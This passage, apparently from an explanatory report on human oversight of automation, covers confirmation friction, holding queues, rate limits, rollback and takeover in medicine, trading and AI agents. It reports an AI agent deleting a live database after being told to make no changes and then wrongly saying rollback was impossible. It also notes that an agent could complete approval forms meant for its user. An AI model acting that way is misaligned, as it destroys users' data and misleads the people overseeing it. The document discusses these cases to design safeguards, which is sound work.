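They then ran a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click to confirm them. Another could not open the order screen until they had typed the patient's initials, gender and age. A control group ordered as usual. Other hospitals have tried similar designs, with these results:

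| What the clinician had to do | Reduction in wrong-patient orders | Time per ordering session |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm the identity shown | 16% | One click |
| Re-enter initials, gender and age | 41% | 6.6 seconds |
| Re-enter initials and year of birth | 35% | 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 with practice |
| Wait 2.5 seconds, then confirm | 30% | 4.2 seconds |

The first two rows come from Adelman's trial, so the comparison between them is the most reliable. Re-entry prevented more than twice as many errors as the click. The third row comes from *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), which describes an eight-week project in one emergency department. Staff there said the prompt often made them realize they had the wrong patient before they typed anything.

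Interviews with clinicians suggest why this works. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of wrong-patient orders, and clicking on a neighboring name in a list for only 10.6%. A clinician who has just dealt with a question about one patient may still have that patient's record open while thinking about another. They can click "confirm" without thinking of any particular patient, but if they start to type the initials of the patient they have in mind, they are likely to notice the mismatch.

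*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) studied the forced wait in the last row in five emergency departments. Two years later, errors were still 24.8% below their original level, so habituation had removed only a small part of the benefit. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the wait added about two minutes to each shift. But errors were already rare, and preventing one retract-and-reorder event took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, or nearly 1,300 confirmations at 4.2 seconds each.

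Those 1.5 hours prevented an error that the clinician would probably have corrected anyway. The measure counts only near misses, because an order has to be canceled to appear in it. Spector and colleagues say that near misses are up to 100 times as common as errors that reach the patient. If the wait prevents both in the same proportion, stopping one error that would have reached a patient could take up to 150 hours of waiting. The measure can also mislead when friction changes how often people catch their own mistakes. If clinicians trusted the prompt and stopped checking afterwards, they would cancel fewer wrong orders, and the drop in cancellations would look like an improvement.

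Hospitals may be able to get some of the same benefit without friction. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* analyzed more than 2.5 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record showed the patient's photograph. Clinicians didn't have to click or type anything, and a face is easy to recognize after an interruption. The study was observational, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the result.

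### Friction before accepting an AI's answer

Re-entering a patient's initials protects clinicians against their own slips. People who work with AI also need protection against the AI's mistakes, which can look as polished as its correct answers. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a design that interrupts people before they quickly accept an answer. The idea comes partly from medicine, where a doctor may take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis.

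In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were based on a misidentified ingredient. Some participants immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. Others decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

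| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three forms of friction | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | n/a | 49% |

Friction clearly reduced over-reliance, but it offset less than half of the harm from the wrong suggestions. The three forms of friction did not differ significantly. If that holds in larger studies, a designer could choose the simplest, which is probably the button.

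Friction did not raise overall accuracy, with people identifying the right ingredient 57% of the time with friction and 56% without. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so these averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with friction, at about 67% compared with 72%. This estimate is rough but plausible, because people who question the AI more will also reject some good suggestions. Such friction is therefore most useful where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a right one.

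Participants found the designs with friction more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey could lead a company to choose the less safe version. Friction mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, friction raised their share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%. Among other participants, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

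Results from a meal-planning task may not carry over to professional judgments. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forms of friction did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If the same is true of friction, making people pause will do little unless they also have an easy way to check the AI's answer.

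Recent work on chatbots shows that friction can have serious drawbacks. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six versions that were harder to use, and without AI. One version required prompts of at least 20 words, another hid its answer after 15 seconds, and a third replied only with questions.

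All six versions increased workload and frustration. Participants needed about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and roughly twice as long with the most demanding versions. On average, every version with friction was slower than writing without AI, so the friction erased any time the chatbot could have saved. But participants felt more strongly that the text was their own, and with most versions they remembered more of it. The study did not test whether they caught more of the chatbot's mistakes.

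Some participants worked around the friction. One reached the 20-word minimum by adding strings of single letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier answers. The version that asked people to draft their own answer first increased frustration the least. This makes it a promising form of friction for work that people do all day, although in this study it did not improve their memory of what they had written.

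### Conditions for useful friction

Friction works best when it is rare. Suppose the emergency departments in Green's study showed the forced wait only to clinicians who had just switched from another patient's record, and these sessions were a tenth of the total but contained half of the errors. If the wait remained as effective in those sessions, the time needed to prevent one error would fall from 1.5 hours to 18 minutes. Clinicians would also see the prompt less often and might take it more seriously. However, the wait would not prevent any errors in the other sessions, where the other half occur.

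The friction should also target a specific error, and the person's answer should reveal whether they have made it. Asking a clinician to enter the patient's initials reveals when they have the wrong record open, because the patient they have in mind has different initials from the patient on the screen. A stock reason such as "will monitor" doesn't show whether the clinician has made an error.

A check works better if the person has to look up the answer somewhere other than the record that may be wrong. The nurse in San Francisco who had 39 pills for one patient would not have caught the error by typing "39" again, since she would have read it from the same faulty order. If the system had asked for the highest normal dose, she would have had to consult a drug reference or the pharmacist, and either would have exposed the error.

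Before an AI agent can delete a database, a company could require someone to type the database's name and look up when its last separate backup was made. Typing the name guards against deleting the wrong database. Looking up the backup could reveal that there is none, or that the same command would erase it too, as happened at PocketOS. But the agent must not be able to fill in the answers itself. Typing slows people down far more than software, and an agent that works with its user's access rights may be able to complete a form meant for that user. The request therefore has to reach the person through a channel the agent cannot use, such as a separate device.

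Finally, people need a way to act quickly in an emergency. Deleting a database can usually wait, but not if the database is exposing customers' medical records to the public. In that case, the company could let an engineer cut off outside access without any friction and keep the block on deletion. This stops the exposure within seconds, and the engineer can restore access if the alarm was false.

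## Slowing, limiting and undoing automated actions

An engineer can cut off outside access to a database without much thought because restoring it takes seconds. Designers can make other automated actions similarly low-risk by delaying them, limiting how much they do at once or making them reversible. When everything goes well, the person doesn't have to read, type or approve anything, so there is no prompt to approve out of habit.

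| Design | What triggers it | Time it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding queue | Any action of a chosen kind | A fixed wait, from seconds to days | Nobody finds the mistake before the wait ends |
| Rate or dose limit | The machine reaches the limit | None below the limit | A single permitted action does all the harm |
| Automatic pause | A measurement leaves its normal range | Usually seconds or minutes | The measurement misses the problem, or the trouble continues elsewhere |
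| Staged release | A new version of the machine or its software | Hours to weeks | The first users never meet the fault |
| Rollback | Someone discovers damage | None beforehand, but recovery takes time | The earlier state is gone or no longer fits |

### Holding an action before it takes effect

Gmail's "Undo Send" feature is a simple holding queue. Gmail delays sending a message for up to 30 seconds after the user clicks "Send", and the user can cancel it during that time. Thirty seconds is long enough to notice a wrong name in the address line, but too short to catch a wrong figure in a contract that a colleague won't read until the next day. The right length for a hold therefore depends on how people are likely to discover the mistake.

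Many drug orders could be held for longer than an email. Clinicians cancel many wrong-patient orders within ten minutes, as the retract-and-reorder measure showed. If a drug isn't due until the evening, the system could hold the order for ten minutes before sending it to the pharmacy without delaying the dose, and an order canceled in that time would never reach the pharmacy. Urgent orders would have to skip the hold.

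An AI-drafted order that no doctor has signed is also in a holding queue, but one without a deadline. Everyone may forget it, as clinicians apparently forgot some of the blocked orders in the warfarin trial. The software should at least show which drafts are overdue and who is responsible for them.

A company can delay an AI agent's outgoing messages, payments and deletions while letting it read and calculate at full speed. The delays add up when each step depends on the one before. If an agent must send a supplier six emails in sequence and each is held for ten minutes, the process takes an extra hour. The agent must not have permission to release held actions early. Holding an action only postpones the harm if nobody checks the queue and no automatic check or complaint exposes the mistake before the action is released.

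### McSleepy's one-minute interval

General anesthesia often begins with a drug that puts the patient to sleep, followed by a muscle relaxant that makes it easier to insert a breathing tube. The relaxant also paralyzes the patient's breathing muscles. Until the tube is in, the anesthesiologist usually pushes oxygen into the lungs through a face mask. If neither the mask nor the tube works, the patient gets no oxygen.

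McSleepy, an experimental robot from McGill University in Montreal, gives these drugs automatically. It infuses a painkiller for two minutes, injects the sleep drug propofol and then waits 60 seconds. It also checks the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 calculated from the brain's electrical activity. If the index is still above 60, the patient may not be fully asleep, so the robot gives more propofol and holds back the relaxant. Once the index is low enough, it injects the relaxant, rocuronium.

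*Robotic Anesthesia* (Hemmerling, Taddei and colleagues, 2011) describes the one-minute interval before the robot injects the relaxant as a safety feature. During that minute, the anesthesiologist can check whether mask ventilation works and, if it proves difficult, click a button to stop the injection. This is a veto design, because the injection goes ahead unless someone clicks. The wait causes little delay, since the anesthesiologist would be busy with the mask anyway. But someone struggling to ventilate a patient may need both hands to hold the mask, which would make it hard to reach for a touch screen.

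The button also assumes that withholding the relaxant is the safe choice, and anesthesiologists disagree about that. *Ventilation by mask before and after the administration of neuromuscular blockade* describes the dispute. Some fear that the relaxant will make the upper airway collapse, leaving a patient whom nobody can ventilate or intubate. Others think that remaining muscle tension makes the mask seem not to work, in which case the relaxant would help. A 2013 consensus statement, *Designing intelligent anesthesia for a changing patient demographic*, advised giving the relaxant early to obese patients, who are harder to ventilate. Guidelines now recommend giving it when ventilation is failing, according to *Omitting face-mask ventilation before tracheal intubation in low-risk adults* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

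A small randomized trial supports this advice. *Rocuronium versus saline for effective facemask ventilation during anesthesia induction* (Ide, Nozaki-Taguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of 38 patients' breaths while an anesthesiologist held the mask with one hand. Within a minute, 16 of 17 patients given rocuronium (94%) reached an adequate breath size, compared with 13 of 21 given saline (62%), but the trial's main measure, based on the carbon dioxide patients breathed out, showed no difference.

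The other eight patients in the saltwater group might well have seemed difficult to ventilate during McSleepy's interval. Four of them reached an adequate breath size once the anesthesiologist used both hands. Clicking the button for all eight would have withheld a relaxant that would probably have helped most of them. The button might work better if it paused the sequence and let the anesthesiologist choose between giving the relaxant at once and waking the patient.

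### Limits on rate and dose

A limit on how much a machine can do per minute or per hour doesn't prevent mistakes, but it restricts how much damage they can do before someone steps in:

largest harm before a person stops it = limit × time required

Suppose an AI agent can refund customers up to $500 an hour in total, and staff need three hours to notice and stop a faulty series of refunds. The company can lose at most $1,500. If it can afford to lose only $600, the designer has to lower the limit to $200 an hour or enable staff to notice and stop the refunds sooner.

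The calculation works only if the harm comes from many small actions. A limit of one deletion an hour would not have helped PocketOS, where one command erased everything. The limit also has to cover all agents combined, because ten agents that can each refund $500 an hour can together lose $5,000 an hour.

McSleepy keeps the painkiller dose between 0.05 and 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and waits at least 20 seconds between automatic injections of propofol and five minutes between those of the muscle relaxant. It has lower limits because too little anesthetic can also harm a patient, who might wake during surgery. It gives no relaxant in the last 20 minutes of an operation, so that the patient can breathe unaided afterwards. The anesthesiologist can override the robot, but Hemmerling and colleagues say that it questions overrides that violate its safety features.

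One version of the software automatically raises the upper limit for propofol if the robot needs to give more. This may keep a patient with unusual needs asleep, but a faulty sensor that makes a sleeping patient seem awake could also cause the software to raise the limit. Limits protect people better if the faults they are meant to contain can't change them.

A limit that moved with trading volume contributed to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That afternoon, a mutual fund group began to sell about $4.1 billion of E-mini futures (75,000 contracts), whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. An automated program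 set the pace of its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

In a calm market, such a rule keeps one seller from overwhelming the buyers. During the crash, however, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, and the rule allowed the program to increase its selling rate in proportion. Much of that volume came from traders passing contracts on to each other, so it was weak evidence that the market could absorb more sales. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. A fixed maximum per minute, or a rule to stop below a certain price, would not have loosened as volume rose.

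### The five-second halt

The price of E-mini futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilized, and over the next 23 minutes they rose 6.4%.

The mechanism, called stop logic, guards against chain reactions. Many investors place "stop-loss" orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down and trigger the next. FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, explains that the pause gives other traders time to submit new orders, which the exchange can match with the waiting stop-loss orders. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery.

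CME Group has an interest in that conclusion, and one event can't show what prices would have done without the halt. But the timing fits, and the halt had few buy orders left to protect, since just before it the orders waiting to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

A five-second pause is too short for most people to notice a crash, work out its cause and decide what to do. The pause helped because other market participants were ready to act. Most of the new orders probably came from other trading programs and from traders who were already watching closely. The same pause would do little in a workflow where only one supervisor could respond.

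The halt also covered only one market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. Some individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

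Regulators responded with a longer and broader pause. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule approved that June that requires all US exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee later judged that the five-second futures halt had worked well but might be too short after major news. That makes sense, since people need time to read the news and decide what a contract is worth. Kirilenko and colleagues also favor short pauses, followed by an organized reopening in which traders submit orders together instead of racing each other.

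### Knight Capital's release and rollback

Price movements are a poor signal of one company's malfunction, because they show up late and have many other causes. The company can compare its software's trades with its customers' orders. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US shares, didn't do this on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the company lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading.

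To prepare for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight's staff began installing new software on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker on the new orders switched it on. The function split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. A change in 2005 had disabled its count of shares traded, so it kept sending orders, and Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

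Knight had installed the software in stages, but all eight servers began handling orders for the new exchange program when the program started on August 1. A staged release protects a company only if each stage handles real work and someone checks the results. Knight could have sent the first few orders through one server at a time and compared the number of shares traded with the number ordered.

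Even a careful first stage can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects a share p of uses, the chance that it appears at least once in n uses is

P(fault appears) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects one use in a thousand, a first stage of 1,000 uses has a 63% chance of triggering it, and a stage of about 3,000 has a 95% chance. At Knight, the fault affected every order on the eighth server, so a single order would have exposed it. But that order could have been expensive, because the 212 orders cost the company an average of about $2.2 million each. A first stage therefore also needs a spending limit.

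Knight had a good opportunity to prevent the losses before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the old function in an error message, so they had nearly an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

A limit that blocked orders could have stopped the trading soon after it began. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Senior staff saw the account growing, but their screen didn't show the limit, and its figures were delayed and inaccurate under the heavy load. In 45 minutes Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or roughly $2.5 million every second. An automatic cutoff at $2 million would have triggered almost at once. A cutoff at $100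 million would have triggered in about 40 seconds and, if losses grew in proportion to the positions, would have kept losses to about $7 million. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

Staff looked for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because the old, faulty function was still on those servers, and incoming orders carried a marker that now switched it on there too. The rollback restored the old software but not the old orders, which had never carried that marker while the faulty function was in place. Before relying on a rollback, a company has to test whether the earlier version still works with everything that has changed around it.

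### When the wait ends without an answer

A timed hold or pause needs a rule for what happens if nobody responds. The machine can go ahead, cancel the action or do something more limited.

Futures trading resumed after five seconds whether or not anyone had placed an order. This was reasonable because keeping a market closed also harms people who need to buy or sell, and because the exchange could halt trading again. McSleepy also goes ahead if nobody clicks its button. The anesthesiologist is beside the patient and already trying the mask, so if they don't click, ventilation is probably working. A supervisor who doesn't respond during a meeting may simply not have seen the message.

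When an AI agent tries to delete a production database, canceling the deletion is usually better. If the request was legitimate, the agent can make it again later, with some delay and extra storage use. However, the cancellation has to cover all the steps that depend on one another. If an agent has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another, canceling only the second step leaves the customer worse off than completing the transfer or never starting it.

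Sometimes a limited action is the best choice because neither going ahead nor canceling is safe. If McSleepy loses the signal from the brain sensor during an operation, stopping the propofol could wake the patient, and adjusting the dose to a false reading could deliver far too much. The robot continues with the average dose of the previous five minutes. This dose is a sensible guess for a short time, but it becomes less reliable when the surgeon makes a new incision or the patient starts to bleed, so such a stopgap should come with an alarm.

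Designers can find similar partial actions for agents. An agent that gets no answer can save an email as a draft, suspend a user's account instead of deleting it, or move files to a folder from which people can restore them.

### Workspaces, snapshots and undo for AI agents

An isolated workspace gives an agent a copy of the files or data to work on. Programmers commonly use a branch, which is a separate line of changes to the same code, or a container, which closes a program off from the rest of the computer. The agent can work without interruption, and the original stays the same until someone accepts the changes. But an agent that can also reach the live database or send email from the workspace can still do harm outside it.

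A snapshot saves the state of files or data so that people can return to it later. In September 2025, Anthropic added a version of this to Claude Code, which saves the code before each of Claude's edits and lets the user rewind to an earlier point. At launch, this covered edits made with Claude's own editing tools but not changes made through shell commands, so users could not rely on it to recover files that a command had deleted.

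In 2024, Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a broader approach called GoEX. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than in advance. GoEX therefore pairs each action with one that reverses it where possible, and restricts what the agent can access to limit the damage from actions that can't be reversed. This works well if the result shows the mistake, but a reviewer may not notice one wrong number in a file.

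People can undo an automated deletion only if a copy of the data survives. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. By his account, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive afterwards announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

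PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. If the hosting provider had kept deleted data for a week before erasing it, the company would have had that week, rather than nine seconds, to notice the mistake. Such a delay requires little beyond extra storage, except when the owner needs the data gone quickly, for example because it is illegal to keep. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or delete the copies with the access rights it uses for its work.

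Lemkin's case also suggests that people shouldn't ask the agent whether they can undo something. The storage system should show which copies exist and how long it will keep them, and staff should practice restoring one before they need it.

Restoring a snapshot erases every change made since it was saved, including correct ones such as new bookings. A company that saves its database every six hours would lose three hours of changes on average. It also has to find the damage before the last undamaged snapshot is deleted. If a company kept snapshots for 30 days but took 81 days to discover a damaged record, as long as Anthropic took to report Claude's false tip, every remaining snapshot would contain the damage.

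### Effects that nobody can take back

Undo works best for effects that stay inside a system the company controls. Once an action reaches other people, the company can often only compensate for it. It can send a correction after a wrong email, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message. Replacing a leaked password prevents further use of the old one but doesn't reverse what someone has already done with it, and some leaked information, such as a patient's diagnosis, can't be replaced.

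Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but only at the prices available by then, so selling them didn't restore its earlier position. Exchanges can sometimes cancel a trade, but this helps one side at the expense of the other, who may already have resold the shares. After the flash crash, CME Group called for uniform standards, set in advance, for canceling or repricing clearly erroneous trades. With such standards, traders can judge which trades are likely to stand.

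Some effects become easier to reverse as technology improves. Chang and colleagues note that the drug sugammadex can quickly reverse the muscle relaxant rocuronium. An anesthesiologist who has sugammadex at hand has less to fear from giving rocuronium too early. But sugammadex does not reverse propofol, which also suppresses breathing, so the patient may still need help breathing.

A workflow can put an agent's irreversible steps last and protect them more strongly. Suppose an agent has to send 300 invoices. It can prepare them all in an isolated workspace, where mistakes waste only time. The company can then release ten and hold the other 290 until the next day. If a tenth of the invoices are wrong, there is about a 65% chance that the first ten include at least one of them. If a customer complains about it, the company has a reason to stop the rest, even if nobody there has read any of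 the invoices.

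## Taking control of automation that is already running

Taking over a process that is already running, such as a drug infusion or an agent's changes to a live database, is harder than stopping 290 unsent invoices, which are only files in a queue. The person taking over needs to know what the machine has done so far, what it is doing now, and what will happen if it stops. Someone who had been doing the work by hand would already know most of this, but a supervisor may have to work it out after the trouble has begun.

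Automation can also hide signs of trouble. Suppose an automatic pump keeps a patient's blood pressure steady during surgery by adjusting the dose of norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. The patient starts to bleed internally. The pump gives more and more of the drug, so the pressure barely changes, no alarm sounds, and the rising dose is the only sign of the problem. If the pump then reaches its limit or breaks down, the anesthesiologist takes over a patient who seemed stable a moment earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) warns manufacturers about this kind of unnoticed deterioration.

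### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who supervise an automated task and suddenly have to take over often perform worse than people who were doing the task themselves all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published the best-known early experiment on its causes. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or choose an action. The researchers varied how much control participants had before the program failed.

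After the failure, people who had relied more on the program tended to take longer to decide. The delays were associated with poorer situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a program choose a route can skip working out what the information means, which they would have to do to choose one themselves. If this is right, telling supervisors to look at the screen more often won't solve the problem, because they may see every reading without working out what the readings mean together.

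In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if the machine did more of the same job or also took on later stages of it. The stages were gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

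| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation went with better performance in normal operation and worse performance after a failure. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The trade-off looked steepest in six experiments where the automation went from analyzing information to choosing the action. In those experiments, the correlation (tau) between the degree of automation and performance was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a failure. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 figure is weak evidence.

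Onnasch and colleagues advised keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over. An approval prompt keeps a person involved only if they think about the choice.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these results apply to complex workplaces. Most participants were students doing laboratory tasks, and only four of the 18 experiments tested people who weren't students. In those four, more automation improved performance during normal operation once, worsened it once and made no difference twice. Only one of them, a study of air traffic controllers, tested performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

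Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test in a full simulator of a nuclear control room, with expert operators and realistic tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they concluded that the trade-off did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the study had used an unsuitable kind of automation, had assessed situation awareness badly and may have been too small to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their doubts in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

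The evidence is fairly good for beginners on simple tasks, but there is little for professionals. Experts may work out what is happening faster because they know what usually goes wrong. Training might help too, but participants in the 18 experiments never practiced with failing automation beforehand, so the meta-analysis can't show how much.

### How a machine keeps a patient asleep

When a closed-loop system manages anesthesia, a professional may have to take over control of several drugs at once. Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues tested a system that controls propofol, rocuronium and the painkiller remifentanil together (*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, 2023).

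The system judges how deeply the patient is asleep by the bispectral index, the same 0-to-100 number that McSleepy checks, and aims for 45. Patients need different amounts of propofol to reach that level, so the system learns each patient's response. From the start of the infusion, it pairs each index reading with an estimate of the propofol concentration in the patient's body. It fits an S-shaped curve to these pairs, finds the concentration that should give an index of 45, and sets the pump to reach it. It keeps updating the curve during the operation.

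Pain is harder to control automatically because no pain monitor is in wide use. The system instead uses the way the two drugs interact. The more remifentanil a patient receives, the less propofol they need for an index of 45, but the saving shrinks as the remifentanil concentration rises:

propofol needed = c / (remifentanil − a) + b

Both drugs are expressed as concentrations, and the system fits a, b and c to the individual patient. No amount of the painkiller remifentanil can bring the need for propofol below b. The system calculates the point beyond which more remifentanil would reduce that need very little. At this point, the need is only 20% as far above b as it is at the curve's bend.

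To measure muscle relaxation, a monitor sends four small electrical pulses to a nerve and counts how many produce a twitch. The system's target is one twitch.

Other rules guard against waking during surgery. If the brain signal becomes unreliable, the system gradually raises the propofol target. It also never lets the target fall below a minimum, which is lower for patients aged 80 or over. These rules are sensible, but they complicate a takeover. After several minutes of bad signal, the patient may have more propofol in their body than they need, and the anesthesiologist can't rely on the index to reveal it. To choose the next dose, the anesthesiologist needs to know how long the system has been raising the target.

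### What the anesthesia trial measured

Nagata and colleagues randomly assigned 120 patients at five Japanese hospitals to the automatic system or to an anesthesiologist who adjusted the same drugs by hand. They compared the share of surgery time during which each aspect of anesthesia was adequate.

| Aspect of anesthesia | Automatic system | Anesthesiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 96.4% | 89.9% |
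| Pain relief | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Muscle relaxation | 90.8% | 72.3% |
| All three at once | 87.2% | 65.2% |

The automatic system did at least as well overall, which the trial was designed to test, and no patient in either group had a serious adverse event. But most of the 22-point difference in the last row comes from muscle relaxation, which counted as adequate only when the monitor showed exactly one twitch. For sleep and pain relief together, the difference was about six points. Nagata and colleagues consider relaxation less important than those two, and note that many operations don't require constant relaxation.

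All these figures describe the system while it was running. When planning the trial, the researchers allowed for 5% of patients being switched from automatic to manual control, but they did not measure how quickly or how well anesthesiologists took over. The analysis of the drugs' effects omitted one patient in the automatic group who left the study during surgery.

Even if the researchers had recorded every takeover, the trial would have been too small to show much about rare failures. If a serious failure happens once in 1,000 operations, a trial of 60 has only about a 6% chance of including one. The conditions also favored a quick response. An anesthesiologist watched each patient continuously and had good reason to be alert because the system was experimental. Someone who has used the system for a year without trouble may watch less closely, and someone supervising several rooms can't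 watch every patient at once.

Nagata and colleagues write that the anesthesiologist must monitor the system continuously and respond quickly if a sensor or an infusion line fails. The system's safety depends on this response, which the trial did not test. Unlike McSleepy's one-minute interval, which comes at a predictable moment, a sensor failure can happen while the anesthesiologist is preparing for the next patient.

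Companies in Japan began promoting automated anesthesia in 2023, according to *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* (Ito, Mitarai and colleagues, 2025). Anesthesiologists still switch modes by hand before surgery starts, and Ito and colleagues would like to automate that as well. Their software uses a surveillance camera to detect when staff cover the patient with sterile drapes, typically nearly eight minutes before the first cut. Automating the switch would remove a task from a busy period, but it would also remove a moment when the anesthesiologist has to check what the system is doing, so the display would have to signal the change clearly.

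### The FDA's guidance for closed-loop devices

The FDA's guidance covers closed-loop medical devices such as automatic anesthesia machines, ventilators and insulin pumps. It is not binding, but it describes the handover between machine and person in more detail than most documents on human oversight.

Before automatic control starts, the device should have the patient information it needs, which the FDA calls the entrance criteria. When automatic control ends, the device should give the user whatever they need to manage the patient safely. It should also show clearly which mode it is in and when it changes mode, so that nobody assumes it is still adjusting a dose after it has stopped.

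If the device detects a fault, it should enter a fallback mode. In the FDA's example, a sensor comes loose and the pump continues to deliver the drug at a preset level while it alerts the user. The display should explain why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. It should also show how much of the drug the patient has received and how their vital signs have changed, so that the anesthesiologist doesn't have to reconstruct the last half hour from memory.

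The fallback also has to stay safe long enough for a person to take over. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. If a fixed dose stays safe for six minutes, a typical three-minute takeover leaves three minutes to spare. If the patient's needs are changing quickly and the dose is safe for only two minutes, even a well-designed display may not make the takeover fast enough. The device would need a better fallback, such as a second sensor.

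Returning to automatic control has its own risks. Suppose a device may give at most 200 milligrams of a drug in an hour and has given 120 when its sensor fails. The anesthesiologist gives another 60 by hand, reconnects the sensor and restarts the automation. If the device counts only its own doses, it will allow another 80 milligrams when only 20 remain. The FDA therefore recommends that the device prompt the user to enter the amount given in the meantime.

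The guidance suggests limits on the dose, on how fast it may change and on the total over time, including any drug that the patient's body has not yet responded to. Without the limit on the total, a controller could treat a slow response as a weak one and keep adding more. For a machine that mixes oxygen with anesthetic gas, the FDA gives the example of never letting oxygen fall below 21%, its share in air.

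It also recommends warning the user before a limit becomes a problem, such as when the pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected and the patient has not reached the target. This may be the most useful warning for a takeover, because the automation is still running and the anesthesiologist can look for the cause while treatment continues. For the bleeding patient, a warning about the rising dose could come well before the pressure falls.

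The device should log mode changes, user inputs and the number of times clinicians intervened. Investigators can use the log to find out whether a patient came to harm because the machine failed, the person responded late, or both.

Finally, the FDA suggests exposing users to failures during training. Trainees might work with automation that breaks down, with alarms that fail to sound, and in situations where they notice that they have stopped checking. A trainee who misses a failure in a simulator experiences firsthand how people tend to trust a reliable machine too much, rather than only hearing about it in a lecture. The FDA expects this to encourage critical thinking and build the skills to respond to failures, though it cites no trial comparing such training with ordinary instruction.

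### How closely should a clinician supervise?

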